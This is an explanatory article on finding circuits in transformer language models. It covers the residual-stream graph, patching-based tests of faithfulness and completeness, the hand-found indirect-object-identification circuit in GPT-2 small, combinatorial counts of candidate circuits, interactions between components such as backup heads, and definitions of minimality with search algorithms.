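# Searching for circuits in large transformers and narrowing the search space

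## What is a circuit, and how is a candidate circuit tested?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out one behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs by studying their weights and activations (the numbers they produce while running). Researchers look for circuits mostly in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A large transformer has too many parts to understand all at once, but one behaviour, such as picking the right verb form or the right name, may depend on only a few of them. Researchers who find those parts and show that they are enough to produce the behaviour can explain it without explaining the whole model.

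Circuits are hard to find because any subset of a model's parts is a possible circuit, and there are too many subsets to test them all. Every practical method therefore narrows the search first, which risks discarding parts that matter.

### The transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. To compute the logits, a transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads running in parallel, and each head moves information from some token positions to others. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the vector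 into a larger set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to them and projects the result back to the original size.

For circuits, the important point is that no block replaces the vector. A block reads the current vector, computes something, and adds its output to what was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

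r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block, m(i) is the output of its MLP block, and r(0) is the initial encoding of the tokens. Unroll the recursion and r(i) becomes the initial encoding plus every block output so far. The attention output splits up further, into a plain sum over heads.

So a head in layer 9 finds the output of a head in layer 2 sitting in its input as one term of a sum, whether or not anything in layers 3 to 8 has touched it. Elhage and colleagues make this concrete with "virtual weights": multiply the output weights of an earlier layer by the input weights of a later one, and the product describes how much of what the first writes the second picks up, however many layers lie between. (They set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each block reads it, which they can absorb into neighbouring weights up to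 a variable scale factor.)

This turns the model into a directed graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge, or connection, runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. The graph has no loops because information only moves forward through the layers. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a transformer's code contains no separate connections between distant layers, only the running total. Researchers still draw edges between distant layers because, through that total, an early component can affect a late one directly, as well as indirectly by changing what a component in between does. They therefore can't narrow the search by looking only at neighbouring layers. Even the graph of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has tens of thousands of edges,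 though the model has only 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each.

An attention head reads the residual stream in three ways, through queries, keys and values, and much of the work on circuits treats them separately. The head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it might read from. The match between query and key determines how strongly the head attends to a position, and the value determines what information it moves from there. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing which positions it attends to or what information it moves from them.

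### What counts as a component

Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into components, which is called the granularity. At the coarse end, each component is a whole layer. Most early work used attention heads and MLP blocks. A finer division uses single MLP neurons, meaning the hidden units of an MLP block measured after the nonlinearity. Some papers use "neuron" for any single coordinate of any internal vector, which makes their circuit sizes hard to compare with others. Researchers can also count any of these components separately at each token position, so the same head at two positions makes two nodes.

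The finest units in common use are learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct the model's activations as sums of a few learned directions at a time, and each of these directions is a feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treat these features as nodes and add an error node for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that the features and the error together still sum to the real activation.

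### A running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper studies how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI). For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". A simple rule gives this answer: list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

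To test which parts of the model do this, an experimenter needs a behaviour, a dataset, a counterfactual dataset and a metric. The behaviour here is completing the sentence with the right name. The dataset is a large set of such prompts, which Wang and colleagues generated from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The counterfactual dataset uses the same templates but removes the clue by using three unrelated names. For example, Anna and Peter went to the store, and then Susan gave a drink to somebody. These prompts keep the same grammar but have no right completion. The metric is the logit difference, which is the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 between the two names, and it scored the correct name higher than the repeated one 99.3% of the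 time.

Testing a candidate circuit is then a matter of cutting and splicing two runs of the model. The experimenter

1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activations,
2. runs it again on the original prompt, but overwrites everything outside the candidate with the stored values, and
3. compares the output with that of the untouched model.

If the candidate circuit performs the task, the spliced model should still output "Mary", even though most of its components behave as they would on a sentence with no answer.

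Ablation, the alternative to patching, overwrites a component with a constant, either zero or its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual size of an activation as a kind of fixed offset. They used averages instead, taken over the three-name prompts. Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have left too much in place, since all of those prompts contain a repeated name and the average activation would still carry the information that some name has occurred twice. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer patching with a counterfactual input. They argue that each component then takes only values that it would really produce. However, the mixture of two runs may still be a state the model never reaches by itself. *MIB* makes a smaller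 edit to the IOI prompt, changing only the second mention of the repeated name. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the same benchmark, also uses counterfactual patching for all its evaluations.

The choice of counterfactual affects which components an experiment can detect. A component that behaves the same on both prompts makes no difference when patched, so the experiment will miss it. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual largely defines the task, as does the metric. Two researchers who study "the IOI circuit" with different corrupted prompts may therefore be looking for different circuits.

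### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores summarise the comparison. Write m(M) for the average metric of the intact model M, m(C) for the average when the experimenter has overwritten everything outside the circuit C, and m(∅) for the average when the experimenter has overwritten everything. Marks and colleagues define

Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

For completeness they put the circuit's complement in its place, that is, the model with the circuit taken out:

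Completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Arora and colleagues use the same two measures. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it recovers everything the model does on the task, and a completeness of 0, because removing it leaves none of that behavior. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better. Other papers call the two properties sufficiency and necessity.

Faithfulness subtracts m(∅), the score of the model with every component replaced by an average, because that score can be above or below zero and isn't due to the circuit. Suppose the intact model scores 3.56 and the circuit alone scores 3.10. If the fully ablated model scores 0, faithfulness is 0.87. If it scores 1.0, faithfulness is 0.82, even though the circuit hasn't changed.

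Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components push the model away from the right answer, so a candidate circuit that leaves them out can outscore the full model. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used faithfulness both to find the parts that help with a task and to find all the parts that affect it, and they propose a different summary score for each aim. A faithfulness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which aim it serves. Metrics also vary. Conmy and colleagues mostly compare the model's whole distribution over next tokens with the circuit's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). This captures changes that the difference between two names' scores misses.

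Completeness is the weaker of the two measures as it stands. Removing a handful of important components is often enough to destroy a behaviour, so a circuit that is missing half its members can still score 0, a concern that Mueller and colleagues raise themselves. Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed a much stricter test. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K should perform like the full model without K. This test is meant to detect redundancy. If a model contains two parallel mechanisms, either of which is sufficient, a circuit with only one of them appears faithful. But when the experimenter removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. A circuit of 26 heads has some 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers can only test a sample.

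### The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. To do this, they used a refined form of patching that alters one head's direct contribution to one chosen target and holds the other heads fixed. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

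| Class | Heads | Role in the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | Give a similar signal by another route, attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, read that signal and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
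| Name Mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Do the same with the opposite sign, lowering the score of the name |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are out of action |

The connections run across many layers. Duplicate Token heads in layers 0 and 3 feed into the values of S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. The S-Inhibition heads feed into the queries of Name Movers in layers 9 and 10.

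The evidence for the main route is good. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads with activations from prompts in which the two names had swapped roles, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name nearly as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, later examined the same links without patching, by tracing contributions backwards through single runs. In at least 95% of their traces, the expected class of head was among the sources of the branch being traced, with a median rank of 3 or better. They started from heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, so their results support the links between heads more than the list of heads.

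If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as this account holds, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

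The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with averages. This figure is a plain ratio, with no correction for the fully ablated model. The circuit also looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole classes at a time. But when they chose the subset greedily, adding one node at a time to make the circuit and the model disagree as much as possible, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference they had set out to explain. Something in GPT-2 small outside the circuit's 26 heads therefore also contributes to this behaviour.

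Part of it may be in the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left untouched. Knocking out any single MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all the blocks after the first layer together destroyed the behaviour.

This early work studied a small model, GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and finding the circuit took a team of researchers a good deal of manual patching and intuition. IOI has since become a standard test case on larger models. Mueller and colleagues include it for models up to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, automatically extracted IOI circuits from five models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Those models are still small by today's standards. The hand-found circuit remains useful mainly as an imperfect reference answer for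 checking automated methods.

### The three steps

Conmy and colleagues noticed that several groups, including Wang and colleagues, had followed much the same procedure, and wrote it down to automate part of it.

1. Choose a behaviour, with a dataset that brings it out and a metric that measures it.
2. Fix the granularity, which determines the graph of components and connections.
3. Prune: patch away components and connections, again and again, until only those that the behaviour needs remain.

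*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the first two steps as settled once per behaviour, though in practice people often go back and adjust the dataset or the granularity. The third step is to search the subgraphs allowed by the chosen granularity and find a small one that still produces the behaviour. The researcher then tries to interpret what each surviving part does.

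## How many candidate circuits does a large transformer contain?

The number of candidates depends on how finely the graph divides the model into components and on a few conventions about which connections count as separate. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in the usual graph of GPT-2 small, whose components are attention heads and MLP blocks.

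### Counting the connections in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, with 12 heads and one MLP block in each of its 12 layers. The graph also needs a start, the initial encoding of the tokens, and an end, the output logits. If the layers are numbered from 0 to 11, layer l comes after l complete layers of 13 components each, so its heads can read 1 + 13l earlier outputs, counting the initial encoding. The connections fall into three groups.

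- Into the heads: adding up 1 + 13l over the 12 layers gives 12 + 13 × 66 = 870. Each layer has 12 heads, and each head has separate query, key and value inputs, so every one of those 870 counts 36 times. That makes 31,320. Heads in the same layer can't read each other.
- Into the MLP blocks: an MLP block runs after the heads of its own layer and reads them too, which gives it 13(l + 1) sources. Over 12 layers this comes to 13 × 78 = 1,014.
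- Into the output: the logits read the initial encoding, all 144 heads and all 12 MLP blocks, so 157.

The sum is 32,491, and 96% of it comes from the inputs to the heads, so the total depends heavily on how those inputs are counted. With one input per head instead of three, it would be 11,611. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a paper on retraining models so that their circuits become smaller, lists 2,041 connections for the same model. This is exactly 870 + 1,014 + 157, the total if all the heads in a layer share a single input. A circuit of 100 connections is 0.3% of the model if the total is 32,491 and 5% if it is 2,041, so percentages from different papers are not comparable unless the graphs match.

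The same steps work for any number of layers and heads. For large models, the total is about 1.5 times the square of the number of heads in the model. For CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 40 layers of 40 heads, the total is 3,877,661, which matches the 3.88 million that Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) report in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*.

### From connections to circuits

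A candidate circuit includes or leaves out each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. These choices are independent, so there are 2^32,491 candidates, a number with 9,781 digits.

Not all of these candidates are really different circuits. Some contain a component that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit or whose output goes nowhere, and Hanna and colleagues delete such dead ends before they test a candidate. This barely reduces the number of candidates. A candidate has no dead ends if it keeps all 601 connections that leave the initial encoding or enter the output. The other 31,890 connections can each be kept or removed, so at least 2^31,890 candidates remain.

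Knowing the circuit's size in advance wouldn't narrow the search enough either. When Conmy and colleagues ran their automated search on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it returned 68 connections. There are about 10^210 ways to choose 68 connections from 32,491.

A search over whole components has far fewer candidates. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) represents such a circuit as a binary string with one digit per component. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, so there are 2^156, or about 9 × 10^46, possible strings. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and there are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 heads from 144.

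### Neurons and groups of neurons

Even the list of components is long if each neuron counts as one. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. A Hugging Face configuration file for the model leaves the MLP width unset, so it defaults to four times the width of the residual stream, as Modular's GPT-2 tutorial *Step 01* explains. Each layer therefore has 6,400 neurons, and the model has 48 × 6,400 = 307,200. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) published automatically written explanations for the same number of neurons.

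Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model in which Arora and colleagues look for neuron-level circuits, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752.

Testing each of these neurons alone is quite feasible, but testing groups is much harder because there are far more of them. A set of n neurons contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, and the number keeps rising steeply with group size. The times below assume 1,000 tests a second, which is optimistic, since each test runs a 1.5-billion-parameter model on at least one prompt and usually on hundreds.

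| Neurons per group | Groups in GPT-2 XL | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307,200 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 4.7 × 10^10 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 4.8 × 10^15 | 150,000 years |
| 10 | 2 × 10^48 | 6.5 × 10^37 years |

Faster hardware doesn't help much. Going from pairs to triples multiplies the work by about 100,000, so a machine a thousand times faster would still need 150 years to test all the triples. Real circuits are much larger than triples. Arora and colleagues needed around 200 neurons to reproduce subject–verb agreement almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 10^757 sets of 200 neurons.

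Nearly all pairs of neurons are possible connections. Two neurons in the same layer can't feed each other, but any neuron can feed any neuron in a later layer. GPT-2 XL has 1,128 pairs of layers with 6,400 × 6,400 possible connections each, or 46 billion in total, which is about 98% of all pairs of neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 102 billion, more than twice as many as GPT-2 XL, with one and a half times as many neurons.

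### Linear, quadratic and exponential growth

These counts grow at very different rates. Suppose GPT-2 small had 24 layers instead of 12, with nothing else changed.

| Quantity | 12 layers | 24 layers | Growth with the number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 156 | 312 | Linear |
| Connections | 32,491 | 134,245 | Quadratic |
| Subsets of components | 2^156 | 2^312 | Exponential |
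| Subsets of connections | 2^32,491 | 2^134,245 | Exponential, with a quadratic exponent |

Doubling the depth doubles the number of components and roughly quadruples the number of connections. This squares the number of subsets of components and raises the number of subsets of connections to about the fourth power.

(The growth here is relative to the number of components, not the number of parameters. GPT-2 XL has 13 times the parameters of GPT-2 small but only about 8 times the neurons, because widening a layer adds weights faster than it adds neurons.)

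Papers on circuits sometimes confuse these growth rates. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) write in the introduction to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that models have "exponentially more edges than nodes", though they later give the correct quadratic rate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the number of model runs needed by ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, grows exponentially with the number of nodes. But ACDC tries to remove each edge at most once, so its steps grow linearly with the number of edges, as Bhaskar and colleagues point out, and therefore quadratically with the number of nodes.

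The distinction matters because the two kinds of growth call for different remedies. Quadratic growth makes a search slow, but more computing power or a faster test can offset much of it. At 1,000 tests a second, one pass over the connections of GPT-2 small takes about half a minute, and one pass over those of CodeLlama-13B takes a little over an hour. No amount of computing power is enough to test all 2^32,491 subsets of GPT-2 small's connections. ACDC avoids this problem by testing only a tiny fraction of the subsets, which accounts for any circuits it misses.

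A search with a huge number of candidates isn't necessarily hard. A road network has an enormous number of routes between two cities, yet a route planner finds the shortest one quickly because the length of a route is the sum of the lengths of its roads. Whether circuits allow a similar shortcut depends on how their parts combine.

### Paths through the model

Researchers who trace a behaviour back from the output, as Wang and colleagues did, follow paths, which are chains of components that each read the previous component's output. In each layer, a path can pass through one head or skip the layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a path has 13 options per layer, and there are 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13, paths from input to output. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take over 700 years.

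This count leaves out the MLP blocks. Letting a path either pass through or skip the MLP block in each layer multiplies the count by 2^12, to about 9.5 × 10^16. Also distinguishing whether the path enters each head through its query, key or value raises the total to about 2.7 × 10^22.

A graph with 32,491 connections contains far more paths than connections, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, according to the *gpt config* documentation page, so even without MLP blocks it has 26^48 paths, or about 8 × 10^67. A circuit can be specified by listing its connections rather than its paths, because it contains every path that runs along those connections.

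### Token positions

All the counts so far treat a component as one object at every position in the prompt. But a head may matter at only one token, and a researcher who wants to capture that has to count the head separately at each position.

The IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens. Counting each head and MLP block separately at each position turns GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks into 2,184 components, with 14 × 32,491 = 454,874 connections within positions. The heads' keys and values add connections between positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) counts 593,474 connections for IOI prompts with the names in this order, about 18 times as many as in the graph without positions. For Llama 3 8B, its totals range from 25.7 to 33.8 million.

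Counting each neuron separately at every token of a 100-token prompt gives GPT-2 XL 30.7 million neuron copies, and about 10,000 times as many pairs as when token positions are ignored. The number of paths also grows, because each head on a path can move information to a later token or leave it where it is. For a path through three heads from the first token of the IOI prompt to the last, there are 105 possible combinations of the two intermediate positions.

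Some graphs that are split by position have no direct connections between distant layers, so information crosses the layers one at a time. In the graph used by *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), the nodes are the successive states of each token's vector, and the connections are the operations that lead from one state to the next. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 6,302 nodes on a 100-token input, but 5,022,103 connections. Almost all of the connections come from attention, because each head in a full layer contributes one for each of the 5,050 ways to pair a token with itself or an earlier one.

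### Why each behaviour needs its own search

The graph is the same for every behaviour, but test results for one behaviour don't carry over to another. A connection that makes no difference to predicting indirect objects may be essential for verb agreement. Researchers have worked out what some very small models do on every input from their training distribution, but Conmy and colleagues consider this intractable for language models at present, so researchers study these models one behaviour at a time.

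Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer of about 58 million parameters to perform ten closely related operations on strings, such as copying, repeating and reversing them. They then searched for a circuit for each operation separately, using 16,000 training examples each time. Some of the circuits were partly interchangeable. The circuit for repeating a string, which means copying it twice, could also copy a string once with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit scored 0% at repeating.

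Changing the form of the prompt can change the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B evaluate Boolean expressions, either after an instruction or after a few worked examples. They searched separately in each setting and found two circuits, each with less than 0.04% of the model's connections. The circuits overlapped considerably, and each worked fairly well in the other's setting, so an earlier result can give a new search a useful start. But only 62.7% of the connections in the smaller circuit also appeared in the larger one.

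## Why is it not enough to test components one at a time?

The effect of removing a group of neurons is not always the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. If it were, a researcher could test every neuron in GPT-2 XL separately in five minutes, add up the results to get the effect of removing any group, and keep only the neurons that matter.

But components interact, so the effect of removing one depends on which others are still in place.

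### AND, OR and cancelling pairs

We can test two components, A and B, by removing one or both and checking whether the model's output still matches the original. The components can interact in at least three ways.

- AND: the behaviour needs both. For example, A finds a piece of information and B copies it to the output.
- OR: either component can produce the behaviour without the other.
- Cancelling: A and B make equal and opposite contributions, while a third component, C, does the real work. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a tiny network like this, whose output is A − B + C. On an input of 1, all three components have the value 1. The output is 1 with everything in place, 0 without A, 2 without B, and 1 again without both.

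| A | B | AND: output matches? | OR: output matches? | Cancelling: output matches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removed | Kept | No | Yes | No |
| Kept | Removed | No | Yes | No |
| Removed | Removed | No | No | Yes |

One-at-a-time testing covers only the first three rows. In the AND case, it identifies both components but credits each with the whole behaviour, so the separate losses add up to twice the total possible loss. In the OR case, it identifies neither, and a researcher who therefore removes both destroys the behaviour. In the cancelling case, both components look essential, although the model does just as well with both removed.

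A researcher can also overwrite every component and then restore one at a time. This finds both members of an OR pair, since either one brings the behaviour back, but it misses AND pairs, because one member does nothing without the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this for circuits built from AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs add up. Corrupting parts of a normal run recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, restoring parts of a corrupted run does the reverse, and both recover the ADDER gates. It also shows that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains only one input of each OR gate, so a search for small, faithful circuits tends to leave out spare mechanisms.

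Testing pairs as well helps only with interactions between two components. If any one of three components is enough to perform a task, a researcher has to remove all three to see any effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses a harder case, the XOR of three random bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. All three bits together determine the result, but knowing only one or two doesn't help predict it. Several standard measures of pairwise interaction therefore give every pair a score of exactly zero.

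### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The best-known real example of the OR case is in the IOI circuit, where the eight Backup Name Movers can stand in for the three Name Movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. On the paper's prompts, the intact model's margin in favor of the correct name was 2.57. Removing the Name Movers lowered the margin by only 11%, to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

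To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers again but held the backups at their values from the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

Any ranking based on the intact model can miss backups like these. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect (zero). The two differ only after the main component is removed. The real backups aren't perfectly dormant, but they were still hard to find with single ablation, which scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

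Gong and colleagues' own method compares each head's ablation effect before and after removing the Name Movers and ranks heads by how much the effect grows, which scored 0.94. It needs only two runs per candidate, plus two shared by all candidates, but the researcher must know in advance which heads to remove. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score averaged 0.40, which is no better than guessing.

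"Backup" may be the wrong word for what these heads do. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a main component fails. Instead of deleting a component, they turned its signal down gradually, from its normal value to the value it takes on a counterfactual prompt. A backup that waits for a failure should stay flat and then jump. What they found was closer to a straight line,

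contribution = baseline + slope × signal strength,

with the same slope when the signal is at full strength as when it is gone. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the main signal falls. On this account, ablation releases an opposition that was there all along, which is nearer to the cancelling case than to the OR case.

Most of their evidence comes from a true/false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where 52 of the 81 downstream units they tested were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their method could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results partly fit this account, since the backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model and respond more strongly as more Name Movers are removed. Either way, single ablation makes the main heads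 look less important than they are.

Other models besides GPT-2 also behave this way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the prompt, one after another from Pythia-410M. As the heads were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, and other heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until almost none of the suppression was left. The paper found similar repair in OPT and Llama models.

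### Synergy and redundancy between pairs of heads

Aghilar and colleagues looked for both kinds of interaction directly. They took ten heads from the IOI circuit: three Name Movers, four S-Inhibition heads, and one each of the Induction, Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads. Ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, so they could test every one. For each subset, they replaced the other heads' activations with their averages and measured the logit difference over 30 prompts. They repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts. It took about 21 minutes on a single CPU.

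For each of the 45 pairs, Aghilar and colleagues compared the gain from restoring both heads with the sum of the gains from restoring each one separately. A surplus means synergy, as in the AND case, and a shortfall means redundancy, as in the OR case. The difference depends on which of the other eight heads are present, so each pair has 256 settings. They recorded the largest surplus and the largest shortfall across these settings, so a pair can score for both synergy and redundancy, and its typical interaction is weaker than its scores suggest.

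| Pair of roles | Number of pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and Previous Token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two Name Movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate Token and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Name Mover and S-Inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Two S-Inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate Token and Induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

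The extremes match the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, where S-Inhibition heads depend on the Induction heads' signal and Duplicate Token heads supply a similar signal. The results are less clear for pairs of heads within the same role. A caption in the paper describes these pairs as mainly redundant, but in the ten-head results both kinds show more synergy than redundancy.

The measurements also show that a one-at-a-time test can fail badly on this circuit. With the other nine heads ablated, restoring Name Mover 10.0 (layer 10, head 0) lowered the logit difference by 0.24, and restoring Name Mover 9.9 lowered it by 0.05, so a researcher relying on this test would discard both. In their most favourable settings, the same heads raised it by 0.78 and 0.53.

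Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 26 heads of the circuit, which form 325 pairs. Synergy outweighed redundancy in 204 pairs, and the reverse held in the other 121. Induction and S-Inhibition heads remained strongly synergistic (synergy 0.475, redundancy 0.045). Duplicate Token and Induction heads, now with 12 pairs instead of one, were only slightly more redundant than synergistic (redundancy 0.244, synergy 0.198). Testing every subset of the 26 heads at the speed of the smaller experiment would take about 2.6 years, so these figures presumably come from a sample of subsets.

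### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, because it is the easiest to understand. When components interact, "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings and illustrate them with a six-node network. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and it outputs the XOR of all six nodes.

| x1 | x2 | v1 = x2 | v2 and v3 = x1 | v4 and v5 = x1 XOR x2 | v6 = 0 | Output |
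|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output always equals x2, because v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 never affects it. A circuit here is a subset of the six nodes, and it is faithful if the XOR of its nodes equals x2 on all four inputs. Of the 64 subsets, 16 are faithful.

1. A **quasi-minimal** circuit is faithful and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. The full set of six nodes qualifies, because removing v1 changes the output to 0. It may still contain any amount of dead weight, such as v6.
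2. A **locally minimal** circuit breaks if any one of its components goes. {v1, v2, v3} qualifies: without v1 the output is always 0, and without v2 or v3 it is x1 XOR x2. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful.
3. A **subset-minimal** circuit breaks whichever components go, alone or in groups. {v2, v4} qualifies, since x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) = x2 and neither node is enough alone.
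4. A **smallest** circuit (Hadad and colleagues say "cardinally minimal") has the fewest components of any faithful circuit. Here that is {v1}.

Each definition in the list is stricter than the one before, and the differences are easy to miss even in a network this small. The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} is locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes breaks it, but Hadad and colleagues present it as only quasi-minimal.

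{v1} and {v2, v4} share no nodes, yet both compute the right answer on every input. A search that returns {v2, v4} finds a real way of computing x2 but does not show that a simpler one exists.

### Greedy elimination and its guarantees

Most automated searches use some version of the same loop, including ACDC, which runs it over connections. The basic version makes one pass:

1. Start with the whole model and put its components in some order.
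2. Remove the next component and test whether what remains is still faithful.
3. If it is, leave the component out. If it isn't, put it back.
4. Stop after trying every component once.

On the six-node network, the loop removes v6 and then stops, because each of the other five nodes is essential while the rest are in place. It keeps five nodes when one would be enough, and no other order gives a better result. The gap between the number of nodes kept and the number needed can be arbitrarily large. Hadad and colleagues extend the A − B + C network with any number of extra cancelling pairs, and the loop keeps all of them, though C alone would produce the output.

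A single pass can also miss components that become removable only after it has tested them. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, so the number of tests grows with the square of the number of components.

Binary search is much faster. It removes a block of components from the start of the list, then tries a longer block if the rest is faithful and a shorter one if it isn't. With the six nodes in the order v6, v5, v4, v3, v2, v1, it needs two tests. Hadad and colleagues credit both the method and the idea of quasi-minimality to Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham.

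| Test | Removed | Left | Output | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v6, v5, v4 | v1, v2, v3 | x2 (faithful) | Try removing more |
| 2 | v6, v5, v4, v3 | v1, v2 | x1 XOR x2 (not faithful) | Go back to removing three |

No block length remains between three and four, so the search returns {v1, v2, v3}. It does better than the one-pass loop here because it happened to remove v4 and v5 together. If it runs in the opposite order, starting with v1, both tests fail and it returns all six nodes.

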